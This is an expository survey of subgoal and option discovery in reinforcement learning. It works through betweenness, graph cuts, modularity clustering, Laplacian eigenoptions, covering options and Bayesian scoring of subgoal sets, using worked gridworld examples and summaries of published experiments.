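Suppose each task rewards the agent only at its goal, and let *w*ₛₜ be the probability that the next task starts at *s* and has its goal at *t*. Then *b*(*v*) is the probability that the next task's shortest route passes through *v*, with ties broken at random. In the small example, suppose every task starts in the first room and a fraction *p* have goals in the second. The doorway then scores *p*, and the state before it scores ¾*p* because a quarter of tasks start there rather than pass through it. If *p* is 0, the doorway scores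 0 even though the layout is the same.

This *p*, the fraction of later tasks that need the doorway, also appears in the break-even calculation for options. Weighted betweenness can supply *p*, which a map of the walls does not include, if the agent can forecast its future tasks reasonably well. Most of Şimşek and Barto's experiments used equal weights, so they did not test this part of the proposal.

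### Taxis, toys and forks

Equal weights were enough to find sensible subgoals in two richer environments. One was a continuing version of the taxi task, in which a new passenger appears after each delivery. Betweenness peaked highest at deliveries. It had lower peaks where the taxi reached the passenger, picked the passenger up, or reached the destination with the passenger, and at two squares that restrict movement around the grid. These subgoals closely resemble the skills researchers had written by hand for the task.

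The other was Playroom, where an agent with an eye, a hand and a marker interacts with a light switch, a ball, a bell, a music button and a toy monkey. The music button works only when the light is on. If the bell rings while music is playing, the monkey makes frightened sounds until the music stops. The transition graph Şimşek and Barto drew had six clusters, one for each combination of light, music and monkey states. Betweenness peaked between clusters, so the subgoals were to change the light, the music or the monkey's state. These subgoals are not locations, and the method found them without a description of what the objects were for.

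For Tic-Tac-Toe, Şimşek and Barto gave a weight of 1 to paths ending in a win for the agent and 0 to all others. The position with the highest betweenness let the agent set up a fork, which is two threats at once when the opponent can block only one. Nine other local maxima also allowed an immediate fork, and some trivial ones allowed an immediate win. They built a single option that stopped at any of the ten fork positions, because an agent can rarely force one exact board and a separate option for each would have been of little use.

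To test whether such subgoals help with many tasks, the researchers gave agents 100 tasks with random starts and goals in each of three environments: two rooms, a grid with a shortcut, and Playroom. One agent had only single moves. A second also had options leading to the local maxima of betweenness. A third had the same number of options, with start sets of the same size, but its options led to randomly chosen states. The agent with betweenness options needed far fewer steps than the agent with only single moves. Random subgoals sometimes helped, but much less.

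The random control matters because long-range options can help an agent that would otherwise wander, wherever they lead. In their earlier tests in four rooms, Şimşek and Barto had found that options with random subgoals were much better than single moves alone, though not as good as options whose subgoals were chosen using their score. In both sets of tests, the researchers worked out the subgoals from the full graph beforehand, and in the 2008 tests they also supplied the best policy for reaching each one. An ordinary learner has neither advantage. The results therefore show that these subgoals are useful, but not how hard they are to find.

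Not every subgoal chosen this way is a bottleneck. In the four rooms, some of the options found using the 2007 score led from the corners towards the middle of a room, where nothing constrains movement.

### Where cuts fail

Şimşek and Barto give the shortcut grid and Tic-Tac-Toe as examples of environments where cuts of the whole graph miss good subgoals. A shortcut joins two regions that many other edges already connect, so removing it would not separate them. But many shortest paths use the shortcut, and its two ends are the local maxima of betweenness. L-Cut can handle this case because it works on small samples of the graph.

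L-Cut also fails on a third example. Şimşek and Barto built a grid in which the penalty is 0.001 for moving off a light square and 0.1 for moving off a dark one, so an agent minimizing its total penalty will take a long detour through the gaps between dark areas. Those gaps work like doorways, and betweenness has its local maxima there. But the grid has no walls, so the graph of possible moves has no narrow connection for L-Cut to cut. L-Cut and a related method based on novelty found fewer than one subgoal in every 20 runs, and those were scattered at random.

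A bottleneck can come from reward as well as from walls. Such a bottleneck is a good subgoal for a family of tasks where the goal moves but the dark squares keep their high penalty. If a later task makes that penalty small, the gap becomes an ordinary square, and an agent that keeps using the old option will take an unnecessary detour.

### The cost of a complete map

For a graph with *n* states and *m* edges, computing betweenness takes time proportional to *nm* when all edges have equal weight, and to *nm* + *n*² log *n* when they don't. The flow algorithm in Q-Cut takes time proportional to *n*³. In a grid with a million cells, *m* is about four million, so *nm* is about four trillion and *n*³ is 10¹⁸. L-Cut's running time depends only on the length of its sample. With 500 moves, each round takes at most about 500³, or 125 million, basic steps.

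Şimşek and Barto wanted the same saving for betweenness. A state's betweenness depends on the whole graph, so a fragment can't give a reliable value. They reasoned, however, that a state that stands out from its neighbours in the whole graph will probably also stand out in many fragments. Their incremental version works as follows:

1. After every 1,000 moves, the agent builds a graph from those moves alone and finds its local maxima.
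2. Each state in the graph gets one observation, positive if it is a local maximum and negative if it isn't.
3. A state becomes a subgoal once it has at least 10 observations, of which at least 20% are positive.

Şimşek and Barto ran the method for 40,000 random moves in a grid of six rooms and in the grid where some squares carry larger penalties. The fragments averaged 156 states in the first grid and 224 in the second. They offer the method as a proof of concept and did not test whether agents learned faster with the subgoals it found. A random walk also has to reach a doorway repeatedly to gather ten observations for it, so the method reduces computation but not exploration.

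### Building skills out of smaller skills

Q-Cut, L-Cut and betweenness all produce one layer of options on top of single moves. A long journey may need more layers, such as an option for crossing a building that uses options for crossing rooms. In *Creating Multi-Level Skill Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning*, Evans and Şimşek (2023) get these layers by dividing the graph into clusters and giving the agent an option for moving from each cluster to each neighbouring one. The subgoal is any state in the next cluster, so the agent doesn't need to identify a doorway.

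They look for clusters with high *modularity*, defined as

$$\sum_i\left(e_{ii}-\rho\,a_i^2\right),$$

where *e*ᵢᵢ is the share of the graph's edges that lie inside cluster *i*, *a*ᵢ is the share that touch it at all, and ρ is a setting that controls the size of the clusters. The small graph with two rooms of four states has 14 edges if each two-way link counts once. Put the doorway in the first room's cluster. The two clusters then contain 7 and 6 edges, and one edge runs between them. With ρ at 1, this division scores about 0.35, while a single cluster containing everything scores 0, so the division is better. With ρ at 0.05, the division scores 0.90 and the single cluster 0.95, so merging the rooms is better.

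The Louvain algorithm, a standard way to search for clusterings with high modularity, starts with each state in its own cluster. It moves states between neighbouring clusters as long as this raises modularity, then treats each cluster as a single node and repeats the process. The intermediate results form a hierarchy of small clusters within larger ones. Evans and Şimşek turn each level into a layer of options that call the options in the layer below.

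Many of these options, and all of them in the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, pass through the states that betweenness selects. The main difference is that the clusters also divide the interior of a room, so the agent gets options for moving around inside it as well as for leaving. In five of six environments, agents with these hierarchies learned clearly faster than agents with betweenness options, eigenoptions or other cluster-based options. The exception was Towers of Hanoi, where no method did much better than single moves. The gap was largest in a simulated two-floor office with 2,537 states, where some of the other agents, including the one with eigenoptions, failed to learn at all. The layering itself was useful, since an agent with the same Louvain options learned more slowly when each option called single moves directly.

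As in the earlier betweenness tests, the researchers computed the options from the complete graph and trained them in advance. They also tested an agent that started with no map and rebuilt its hierarchy after 100, 500, 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 steps. In a small grid of rooms, this agent learned only slightly more slowly than the one with the full map and much faster than the one that used single moves.

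### How far these methods scale

The Louvain clustering algorithm can handle very large graphs. In practice, its running time grows roughly in proportion to the number of edges, and it has processed graphs with millions of nodes. Evans and Şimşek applied it to an office with a thousand floors and about a million states, and it produced only eight levels of clusters. That test covered only the clustering, though, and the largest environment in which they report an agent learning has 2,537 states.

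Subgoals are harder to find when states vary continuously, because an agent may never visit exactly the same state twice. Evans and Şimşek sampled 4,000 positions from a game in which a ball rolls around obstacles, and linked each to its ten nearest neighbours. The resulting clusters lined up with the gaps between obstacles, but the state consisted of only two numbers, and they did not report testing whether the clusters helped an agent learn. Klissarov and colleagues conclude that most bottleneck methods struggle with large continuous problems because they need an explicit graph. Spectral methods can avoid building one, and *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) applies them to video games.

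Adding agents also enlarges the graph. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) applied a method like L-Cut to a map with one clear bottleneck, using a million steps of random exploration. The method found the bottleneck easily with one agent and with less confidence with two, but missed it with three or four. This is probably because each state must now record every agent's position. If three agents share the two rooms and can stand on the same cell, there are 51 × 51 = 2,601 different states in which the first agent is in the doorway, so the graph no longer has one narrow place.

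Recent work on search has tried to use clusters of states from some problems to choose subgoals in others. Tuero, Buro and Lelis (2025), in *Subgoal-Guided Policy Heuristic Search with Learned Subgoals*, study puzzles in which a program can look ahead because it knows the exact effect of each move. They apply Louvain clustering to the states explored in failed searches and train a neural network to propose states in neighbouring clusters as subgoals. In BoulderDash, which involves collecting diamonds and keys, their program solved all 10,000 puzzles in a hard set during training. The same search without subgoals solved 19 in the allotted 16 hours. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the clusters revealed no helpful structure, and the subgoals brought no such gain in training.

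*Structure-Induced Information for Rerooting Levin Tree Search*, a follow-up by Tuero, Buro and colleagues (2026), shows how quickly irrelevant detail can undo this. BoulderDash levels contain dirt, which disappears when the player walks over it and doesn't affect the task. Each dirt cell can double the number of states, so 50 cells allow up to 2⁵⁰, or about a quadrillion, arrangements. The researchers increased the dirt and compared the earlier program with two that generate no subgoals. One of these gives more search effort to states in small clusters, and the other to states that a learned estimate places close to the goal. The table shows how many of the 10,000 training problems each program solved.

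| Share of dirt | Generated subgoals | Clusters only | Distance estimate only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 9,998 | 9,999 |
| 20% | 10,000 | 9,997 | 9,997 |
| 30% | 11 | 9,964 | 9,996 |
| 40% | no result | 9,903 | 9,994 |
| 50% | no result | 605 | 9,995 |

Tuero and colleagues attribute the collapse at 30% to the network that generates subgoals, which has to reproduce a whole future state, including the dirt. Clusters alone worked for longer but also failed at 50%, while the simple distance estimate was barely affected. Because that estimate is specific to the goal, the comparison doesn't test subgoals that an agent could reuse when the goal changes. But for solving a given kind of puzzle, the layout may be less informative than a rough estimate of the distance to the goal.

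Using whole states as subgoals causes the same problem for robots. In *Going Beyond State-Reaching*, Bagaria, De Mello Koch and Konidaris (2026) describe a robot that learns to grab a cup from a cluttered table. If its subgoal includes the position of every object, it needs a new option whenever someone moves a plate. When their agent sees something unusually novel, it works out which parts of the image account for the novelty and makes only those parts the subgoal, without analysing a graph. In three image-based environments, including the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, it outperformed agents without options and an otherwise similar agent whose subgoals covered the entire image.

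Graph methods could use the same idea if each node stood for an abstract state, as Evans and Şimşek suggest. For example, all the table arrangements in which the robot holds the cup would become one node. Cuts, betweenness and clustering would then work as before on a much smaller graph. The agent would first have to learn which details it can safely ignore, which Evans and Şimşek list as a key open problem.

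## What do eigenoptions find, and are those states bottlenecks?

L-Cut uses an eigenvector of a matrix built from the agent's moves to find a narrow connection between two regions. An *eigenoption* uses an eigenvector of a similar matrix to set the agent's direction of travel. The first eigenoptions an agent finds tend to take it through a doorway to somewhere beyond it, so the doorway isn't the subgoal.

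### The graph Laplacian

Give every state in a transition graph a number, and think of it as the state's height. For each state, add up the differences between its height and the heights of its neighbours. The *graph Laplacian* is the matrix that does this sum for all states at once. If every move is reversible, it is

$$L = K - W,$$

where *W* has a 1 for each pair of adjacent states and a 0 everywhere else, and *K* lists each state's number of neighbours along its diagonal.

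An *eigenvector* of *L* is a set of heights *e* that *L* only multiplies by a constant λ, called the *eigenvalue*, so that *Le* = λ*e*. If *e* has length 1, λ equals the sum of the squared height differences across all edges, so a small eigenvalue means that heights change little from one state to the next. The smallest eigenvalue is 0, and in a connected graph its eigenvector gives all states the same height. The second eigenvector, which has the next smallest eigenvalue, is the smoothest one whose heights vary.

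In the small graph of two four-state rooms from the betweenness example, the second eigenvalue is about 0.21. If the states away from the doorway in the first room have height 1, the state next to the doorway has height 0.79 and the doorway has height 0. The second room mirrors the first, with heights of −0.79 and −1. The height drops by 0.21 inside each room and by 0.79 on each side of the doorway. A cutting method finds the steep part, where the rooms join, but an agent following an eigenoption climbs to the top, which is inside a room.

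### Climbing an eigenvector

Machado, Bellemare and Bowling (2017), in *A Laplacian Framework for Option Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*, turn each eigenvector into a pseudo-reward:

$$r(s,s') = e[s'] - e[s].$$

The agent receives a positive reward when it moves to a state where the eigenvector's value is higher, and a negative reward when the value is lower. Nearly every move gives it some feedback, so it can start learning before it has reached a distant subgoal. Reversing all the signs of an eigenvector gives another valid eigenvector, so each one yields two options, one that seeks high values and one that seeks low values.

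Machado and colleagues also give the agent an extra action that ends the option and gives a reward of 0. The option stops in any state where no move has a positive expected total of discounted pseudo-reward, and it can start in any other state.

There is always at least one state where it stops, provided the number of states is finite and the discount γ is below 1. To see why, rearrange the total that an agent collects from state *s*₀ onwards:

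$$\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\big(e[s_{t+1}]-e[s_t]\big)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge 1}\gamma^{t-1}e[s_t]\;-\;e[s_0].$$

The first term on the right is a weighted average of the heights the agent will pass through, with weights that add up to 1. The total is therefore that average minus the present height. At the highest state the total can't be positive, so the option stops there.

An option can also stop at a lower peak. Suppose three states in a row have heights 2, 1 and 2.05, and γ is 0.9. Moving from the first to the third gives a reward of −1 and then 1.05, which discounting reduces to 0.945. The total is −0.055, so the option stops at the first state.

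### Three states in a row

The smallest environment with a doorway has three states in a row, A–D–B, where D is the doorway. Its Laplacian is

$$L=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1&0\\-1&2&-1\\0&-1&1\end{pmatrix},$$

and the eigenvalues are 0, 1 and 3.

| Eigenvalue | Heights of A, D and B | Where the option stops | Where it stops with signs flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1, 1 | Everywhere | Everywhere |
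| 1 | 1, 0, −1 | A | B |
| 3 | 1, −2, 1 | A or B | D |

An agent that starts at B and follows the second eigenvector earns 1 for stepping onto doorway D and another 1 for continuing to A, so it has no reason to stop at the doorway. With the signs flipped, it travels from A to B instead. Only the third eigenvector, flipped to (−1, 2, −1), produces an option that stops at the doorway, because the agent earns 3 for stepping onto D from either side and would lose 3 by leaving.

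Machado and colleagues prefer the smoothest eigenvectors, those with the smallest eigenvalues, so in this example their agent would get the options for crossing the doorway before the one for stopping there. The same happens in the two four-state rooms, where the third eigenvector is the first to peak at the doorway.

Their experiments use a *normalised* Laplacian, which divides each entry by the square roots of the two states' neighbour counts. In the row of three, the third eigenvector becomes (1, −√2, 1), but the options from the second and third eigenvectors end in the same places as before. The first eigenvector is no longer flat, because its heights are now the square roots of the neighbour counts. It peaks at D only because D has two neighbours and each end has one. In a grid, it is lower at a doorway than in the middle of a room, because the doorway has fewer neighbours.

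### Where eigenoptions end in larger grids

Machado and colleagues computed eigenoptions for an open ten-by-ten room, an I-shaped maze, and a grid of four rooms. The open room has no bottleneck, and its options took the agent to places such as the corners. In the maze, some options moved the agent down a corridor.

In the four rooms, the first eigenoptions led to individual rooms, and the fifth was the first to end at the entrance to a doorway. This order makes sense because four nearly separate regions produce four very smooth eigenvectors, one that is constant or nearly constant and three that assign the rooms different values. For an eigenvector to peak at a doorway, its values must rise and fall over a shorter distance, which makes its eigenvalue larger.

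Later eigenvectors rise and fall more often, so their options also tend to be shorter. In the open room, the fourth eigenoption stopped about twice as often as the second. An agent with many eigenoptions can therefore choose between long trips across the grid and short ones within a room.

### Why doorway options can slow exploration

To compare sets of options, Machado and colleagues introduced *diffusion time*, the expected number of steps an agent takes to get from one randomly chosen state to another if it picks actions at random. To compute it, they fix a destination, average the expected number of steps to reach it over all starting states, and repeat this for every destination.

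Giving the agent four options in the four rooms, one per room and each leading to the nearest doorway, increased the diffusion time. An agent with these options keeps returning to the doorways and rarely gets deep into a room. In the earlier five-by-five room, for example, an agent that chooses with equal probability among four moves and a doorway option makes an average of only four single moves between trips to the doorway. The far corner is six moves from the cell beside the doorway, so even if the agent headed straight there, it would have only a 26% chance (0.8⁶) of arriving without picking the option.

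Adding the first few eigenoptions also increased diffusion time, because one long option can undo dozens of single moves. As Machado and colleagues added more, diffusion time fell well below that of an agent with only single moves. The options then ended in enough different places, at enough different distances, to spread the agent across the grid.

Machado and colleagues define diffusion time in steps, but Klissarov and colleagues define it in decisions. If a whole option counts as one decision, this improvement in diffusion time doesn't necessarily mean fewer moves. The result for doorway options would then be even more striking, since they slowed exploration even though each trip counted as only one decision.

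Having many long options was not enough. Machado and colleagues tried options that led to randomly chosen states, adding them in 24 random sequences. Most sequences raised diffusion time by several orders of magnitude until the agent had an option for reaching nearly every state. But random subgoals sometimes helped in Şimşek and Barto's tests. One likely reason for the difference is that Machado and colleagues' random options could start anywhere in the grid, so they could pull the agent away from wherever it was.

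The pattern was similar when the agent had to learn to reach a goal in the opposite corner of the grid from where it started. It explored by choosing at random among single moves and options, and used that experience to learn a policy made only of single moves. Adding a few eigenoptions could slow learning, while 64 gave the best results. With other starts and goals in the four rooms, agents with 64 eigenoptions nearly always beat agents with only single moves. They also beat agents with doorway options when the goal was far from a doorway, but the doorway options were more competitive when the goal was near one. The researchers supplied the full transition graph, so these tests leave out the work of discovering the options.

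### Why eigenoptions carry over to new goals

To compute eigenoptions, an agent needs only a record of which states are adjacent. Eigenoptions are easy to confuse with diverse density and visit counts over many tasks, which can also give an agent reusable subgoals, but computing them doesn't require counting successes or tasks. As with cuts, the resulting subgoals are reusable because the calculation doesn't use reward.

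An agent can get an option that few tasks may need. In the row A–D–B, it gets the option from B to A even if every future goal is at B.

In *The Eigenoption-Critic Framework*, Liu, Machado and colleagues (2017) trained an agent's options on a mixture of the eigenvector's pseudo-reward and the task's reward. The agent chose among these options using the task's reward alone. In a four-room grid, the goal moved every 1,000 episodes without warning. An agent whose options used only the task's reward did better on the first goal, given enough experience. The agents with mixed rewards did better on most of the later goals, especially when the goal moved to a different room. A mixture with 75% pseudo-reward worked best. The same reversal after the first goal appeared in a continuous game in which a ball rolls around obstacles.

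### Learning the same directions without a map

Computing *L* directly requires a list of all the states and edges. Machado and colleagues also gave a method that uses sampled transitions. The agent stores each new transition as the difference between its observations before and after the move, and a standard matrix decomposition extracts directions from the stored list. If each state has its own entry in the observation vector and the list contains every transition once, these directions are exactly the eigenvectors of *L*.

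The researchers tried this on Atari games, using the 1,024 bits of the console's memory as the observation and a sample of 25,000 transitions. In *Freeway*, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, one option scored 28 points without using the game's reward. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, options led to staircases, ropes and doors. But the researchers looked through all 1,024 options for each game and chose moves by looking one step ahead in the emulator. The test therefore shows that the data contained useful directions, but not that an agent could have picked them out.

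A second approach uses the *successor representation*, which records how often an agent should expect to visit each state in future. For a given policy, its entry for states *s* and *s′* is the expected number of visits to *s′* after starting in *s*, with later visits discounted. As a matrix it is

$$\Psi = (I-\gamma P)^{-1} = I+\gamma P+\gamma^2P^2+\dots,$$

where *I* is the identity matrix and *P* holds the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state in one step.

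Suppose an agent in the row A–D–B moves left or right at random and stays put when it hits an end wall, and γ is 0.9. Starting from A, its expected discounted visits are about 4.36 to A, 3.10 to D and 2.54 to B. Here *P* equals *I* − *L*/2, so *P*, its powers and Ψ also rescale any vector that *L* only rescales. The successor representation therefore has the same eigenvectors as the Laplacian. The Laplacian's eigenvalues of 0, 1 and 3 become 10, 1.82 and 0.69, so the smoothest eigenvectors now have the largest eigenvalues instead of the smallest.

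The match is this exact only when the agent's moves are symmetric between states, as they are here. But the agent can learn Ψ one move at a time, using much the same update as for a value function. In place of the reward, the update uses 1 for the state the agent is in and 0 for every other state.

*Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) presents the successor representation as a natural basis for finding options. It describes a cycle in which the agent learns a representation, derives options from it, and uses them to gather experience that improves the representation. Covering eigenoptions are one version of this cycle. The agent keeps adding options that take it to states it has rarely visited, and it can start before it has seen the whole environment.

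### Joining the two ends

Jinnai, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Discovering Options for Exploration by Minimizing Cover Time*, use only the second eigenvector. *Cover time* is the number of steps a random walk takes to visit every state, measured from the worst starting point. For a graph with *n* states, its expected value is at most roughly

$$\frac{n^2\ln n}{\lambda_2},$$

where λ₂ is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the normalised Laplacian. Raising λ₂ therefore lowers this upper limit.

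Their method creates *covering options*. It finds the states with the highest and lowest values in the second eigenvector and adds an option in each direction between them. It then adds the connection to the graph as an edge, recomputes the eigenvector and repeats. In the row A–D–B, the first two options connect A and B, so neither starts or ends at the doorway, D. The new edge turns the row into a triangle and raises λ₂ from 1 to 3 under the unnormalised Laplacian used above.

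Jinnai and colleagues compared eight covering options with eight eigenoptions, which they simplified so that each could start in only one state.

| Options added | Expected cover time, four rooms | Expected cover time, open 9×9 grid |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,094.8 | 460.5 |
| Eigenoptions | 695.9 | 261.5 |
| Covering options | 672.0 | 258.6 |

Both methods cut cover time by more than a third, and the difference between them is small. In these figures, each option counts as a single edge, however many moves it takes. When agents learned tasks with the options, covering options did at least as well as eigenoptions, though Jinnai and colleagues averaged over only five runs.

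A new pair of options is guaranteed to improve the upper limit only if no other eigenvector shares the second-smallest eigenvalue, λ₂. If another does, no single new edge can raise λ₂. This is true of the triangle, for example, whose eigenvalues are 0, 3 and 3.

### From small mazes to video games

A video game has too many states for an agent to store an entry for each, so newer methods train a neural network to estimate an eigenvector's height for any observation. As Klissarov and colleagues explain, training pushes the network to give similar outputs for observations that occur close together in time, while keeping its outputs independent of one another. The pseudo-reward is still the height after a move minus the height before it.

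Klissarov and Machado (2023) used such estimates to find options in 3D navigation tasks and Atari games. Their options also helped when both the goal and the layout of the environment changed. The agent learned online but used its options only to explore, occasionally picking one at random and following it until it ended.

Kotamreddy and Machado (2025), in *A Study of Value-Aware Eigenoptions*, compared agents that use eigenoptions only to explore with agents that also learn each eigenoption's value and use it to choose among them. In grids of four and nine rooms, with the options computed beforehand, the agents that learned these values reached the goal sooner in nearly all set-ups. They also usually beat agents with doorway options.

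To separate learning from exploration, Kotamreddy and Machado then restricted the agents to single moves during training and let them use options only when tested. Agents with eigenoptions improved faster at first, but could keep taking roundabout routes for longer than agents with doorway options. An eigenoption may carry the agent past the point where it should turn, whereas a doorway option takes it to a doorway, which any route between rooms has to pass through.

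When the agents had to discover their eigenoptions as they went along, learning the options' values helped in most runs but badly hurt a few. In one bad run, the agent got close to the goal early on, but another option took it away before it had made enough single moves to reach the goal. With images as input, learning option values gave a slight advantage in the nine-room environment and none in the four-room one.

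Wayfarer, the agent in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* by Lintunen and Machado, learns the eigenvector estimates, the options and their values all at once from a single stream of play. An option could collect pseudo-reward without doing anything if it is rewarded for slow, smooth changes on the screen, such as those of a countdown timer. To favour features that the agent can control, Wayfarer also trains its network to predict which action led from one observation to a later one.

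Wayfarer played ten Atari games known for difficult exploration or long-delayed rewards. Its median score after 200 million frames was 0.69, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human scores 1. It beat Rainbow and IQN, two established agents that also learn from a single stream of play, and matched DreamerV3, which learns a model of the game and plays several copies at once. After 100 million frames, Wayfarer's median score was 2.51 times that of a version without options, but its mean was only 1.21 times as high, so how much the options helped depended heavily on the game.

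The smoothest features separated weakly connected regions of a game, and the options took the agent from one region to another. In *Private Eye*, 6% of the way through training, an option from the smoothest feature could already lead the investigator to a gun, which otherwise takes about 600 correct single moves. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, two options learned in the first room also descended ladders, used ropes and avoided skulls in rooms the agent had never seen. The researchers selected these examples, which don't show how often options transfer.

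Each of Wayfarer's options has the same fixed chance of ending at every step, with no set stopping state. It therefore gives the agent a direction to follow for a while rather than a destination. An option may take the agent through a bottleneck, but it would stop there only by chance.

### Bringing back reward and visit counts

An eigenoption that ignores reward can lead the agent through states with large penalties. *Reward-Aware Proto-Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Tse, Chandrasekar and Machado, 2025) replaces the successor representation with the *default representation*, which neuroscientists had used to model planning. Both add up all the routes between two states, weighted by how likely the agent is to take each one under a given policy. The successor representation gives less weight to routes with more steps, while the default representation gives less weight to routes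 with larger total penalties. In the paper's grids, the penalty is 1 for an ordinary step and 20 for a red tile, so one red tile separates two states as much as twenty ordinary steps. This resembles the grid with dark squares, where betweenness identified gaps that had no walls around them.

Tse and colleagues built options from the top eigenvector of this representation and compared them with covering eigenoptions in four grids. The reward-aware agent avoided red tiles better but visited slightly fewer states because it took detours. When the agents also used their experience to learn a route to a goal, the reward-aware one learned much faster. The other agent often crossed red tiles to reach the goal, so it learned that worse route first.

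Tse and colleagues prove that the two representations have the same eigenvectors if every state has the same negative reward, and in such grids the two agents behaved very similarly. When rewards differ between states, taking account of them makes the representation less reusable. The default representation allows quick transfer when only the rewards at final states change, but not when penalties along the way do. It can also cause numerical errors, since large penalties produce extremely small numbers. *The Terminal Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same trade-off between higher returns and wider coverage, and compares options from a third representation with both kinds.

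*Novel Exploration via Orthogonality* (Theophilou and Şimşek, 2025) changes the Laplacian to account for how often the agent has visited each state. Options that climb the resulting eigenvectors lead the agent from states it has visited often to ones it has seldom visited. Klissarov and colleagues report that these options explore small environments even better than earlier spectral options and cope better with moves that the agent can't reverse. The subgoals shift as the agent explores, so a doorway stops being a good target once the agent has passed through it many times. Digney's method and Stolle and Precup's do the opposite and look for states with high visit counts.

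## Which subgoals speed up learning across a set of tasks, and which slow it down?

Diverse density, cuts, betweenness and eigenvectors are ways to pick subgoals, but none of them defines what makes a set of subgoals good. *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy* (Solway, Diuk and colleagues, 2014) proposes that the best set is the one that makes the solutions to the whole task family easiest to discover. In the environments studied, the best subgoals were at bottlenecks, but that result depends on the tasks. Even well-chosen subgoals can slow an agent down if it uses the options at the wrong time or reaches the subgoals by a bad route.

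### Scoring a set of subgoals

Solway and colleagues use Bayesian model selection, a statistical method that compares explanations by how probable they make the data. Here the data are the optimal solutions to every task in the family, and each explanation is an agent with a particular set of options. We can picture the agent's policies as tables that start blank. Each task has its own top-level table, which needs a move or an option for every state. Each option also has a table, which needs a move for every state it covers and is shared across tasks. The *model evidence* for a set of options is the probability that filling in all the tables at random would reproduce every optimal solution.

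To compute it, go through the solutions one step at a time. Whenever a step settles a blank entry, divide by the number of choices that entry had:

$$\text{evidence}=\prod_i \frac{1}{k_i}.$$

If *m* moves are available in a state and *n* options can start there, then

- *k* is *m* + *n* if the step settles only a top-level entry;
- *k* is *m* if it settles only an entry in an option's table;
- *k* is *m*(*m* + *n*) if it settles both, which can happen on the first step of an option;
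- *k* is 1 if it settles nothing new.

Reuse affects the score through the last case. Once one task determines an option's route to the doorway, the agent can follow that route in other tasks without lowering the evidence further.

High evidence also means a short description and a quick search. Writing down all the solutions takes −log₂(evidence) bits. If a random guess has a 1 in 256 chance of being right, finding the answer takes 256 guesses on average. Solway and colleagues prove that the set with the highest evidence minimises the geometric mean of the number of attempts needed to solve a task or learn an option.

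### Why reuse favours doorways

In the two five-by-five rooms, let the agent have four moves in every cell and one option, which leads from anywhere in the west room to the doorway. If each task starts in the far corner of the west room and has its goal in the east room, an agent without the option must choose correctly among four moves seven times to reach the doorway, which takes 14 bits per task. With the option, the agent must learn those seven moves once, again for 14 bits, but each task then needs only one choice out of five, or about 2.3 bits. The route beyond the doorway takes the same number of bits either way.

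Using the option takes 16.3 bits for one task, slightly more than the 14 needed without it. For two tasks it takes 18.6 bits instead of 28, and for ten it takes 37 instead of 140.

A subgoal therefore scores well if many solutions share the route to it. The doorway option's table has 25 entries, one for each cell of the west room, and they apply to all 25 × 25 = 625 tasks that start in the west room and end in the east room. An option that leads to a corner needs a table of about the same size, but few shortest routes to other cells pass through a corner.

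Solway and colleagues applied the score to a grid of four rooms, where the tasks were to find the shortest path between each pair of states. They let the agent divide the grid into regions and gave it an option for each way out of a region. The best division separated the rooms at the doorways. The agent needed an average of 685 attempts to find a solution with the best of the four divisions they compared, and 65,947 with the worst. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, the best division had three regions, one for each position of the largest disk.

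They also simulated learning in the four rooms, with a fixed start and goal. An agent with options for reaching the doorways found the shortest path much sooner than an agent with only single moves, while an agent with options for reaching corners learned much more slowly than either. The choice of subgoal can therefore decide whether options help or hurt. Both sets of options were supplied ready-made, so the simulation leaves out the effort of finding and learning them.

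The score has a similar limitation, because computing it requires the optimal solution to every task in advance. It can judge subgoals that an agent has found, but an agent can't use it to find subgoals for tasks it has yet to solve. Solway and colleagues suggest that bottleneck methods could serve as quick approximations, while noting that the two won't always agree. (They also tested whether people choose the subgoals that the score favours.)

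### When no task needs the doorway

If the walls and the option stay the same but every start and goal is in the west room, the doorway option slows learning. Reaching a goal four steps away takes four choices, so there are 4⁴ = 256 possible sequences with single moves alone and 5⁴ = 625 with the option. The agent never has a reason to choose the option, but adding it more than doubles the expected number of guesses. Specifying a sequence takes about 9.3 bits instead of 8. The best set of subgoals for these tasks therefore excludes the doorway, although it is as narrow as before.

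For a mixture of tasks, suppose a fraction *p* cross to the east room from the far corner and the rest have a goal four steps away in the west room. Each crossing task saves about 11.7 bits, each of the others loses about 1.3, and learning the option costs 14. These numbers fit the earlier break-even formula, with bits in place of steps:

$$N\,[\,11.7\,p-1.3\,(1-p)\,]>14.$$

If half the tasks cross, the option pays for itself after three tasks. If fewer than about one in ten do, it never will.

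Even for a fixed family of tasks, the best subgoals can depend on which paths the agent takes. Two cells are often joined by several equally short paths, and Solway and colleagues had to choose one for each pair. For some choices, the best division of the four rooms also set apart a single cell near the middle of a room. They attribute this to paths that happened to share a few edges, which created a bottleneck where there were no walls. To avoid such bottlenecks, they sampled 100,000 sets of shortest paths and used the one whose traffic best matched betweenness. Selecting paths this way makes the close agreement between the score and bottlenecks a little less surprising.

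### Good subgoals at the wrong time

Options for reaching doorways can also hurt on a task that requires passing through one. Jong, Hester and Stone (2008), in *The Utility of Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, gave an agent perfect options for reaching all four doorways in a four-room grid. Each task started in the upper left room and ended near the lower right corner, so every route passed through two doorways. The agent had the options from the beginning and could use them from anywhere, and it did worse than an agent with only single moves.

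The cause was the same pull towards doorways that Machado and colleagues later measured as an increase in diffusion time. Until the agent finds the goal, all its value estimates are 0, so it chooses at random among four moves and up to four options. Every doorway is at least five steps from the goal, and the chance of choosing five single moves in a row is only about 1 in 30.

Restricting the options removed the problem. One agent received them only after 20 attempts, when it had partly learned which states were valuable, and then improved rapidly. Another had them from the start but couldn't use them in the room with the goal, and it also learned faster than the agent with only single moves. The second restriction depends on knowing which room contains the goal, which the agent would have to relearn for each task if the goal moved between rooms.

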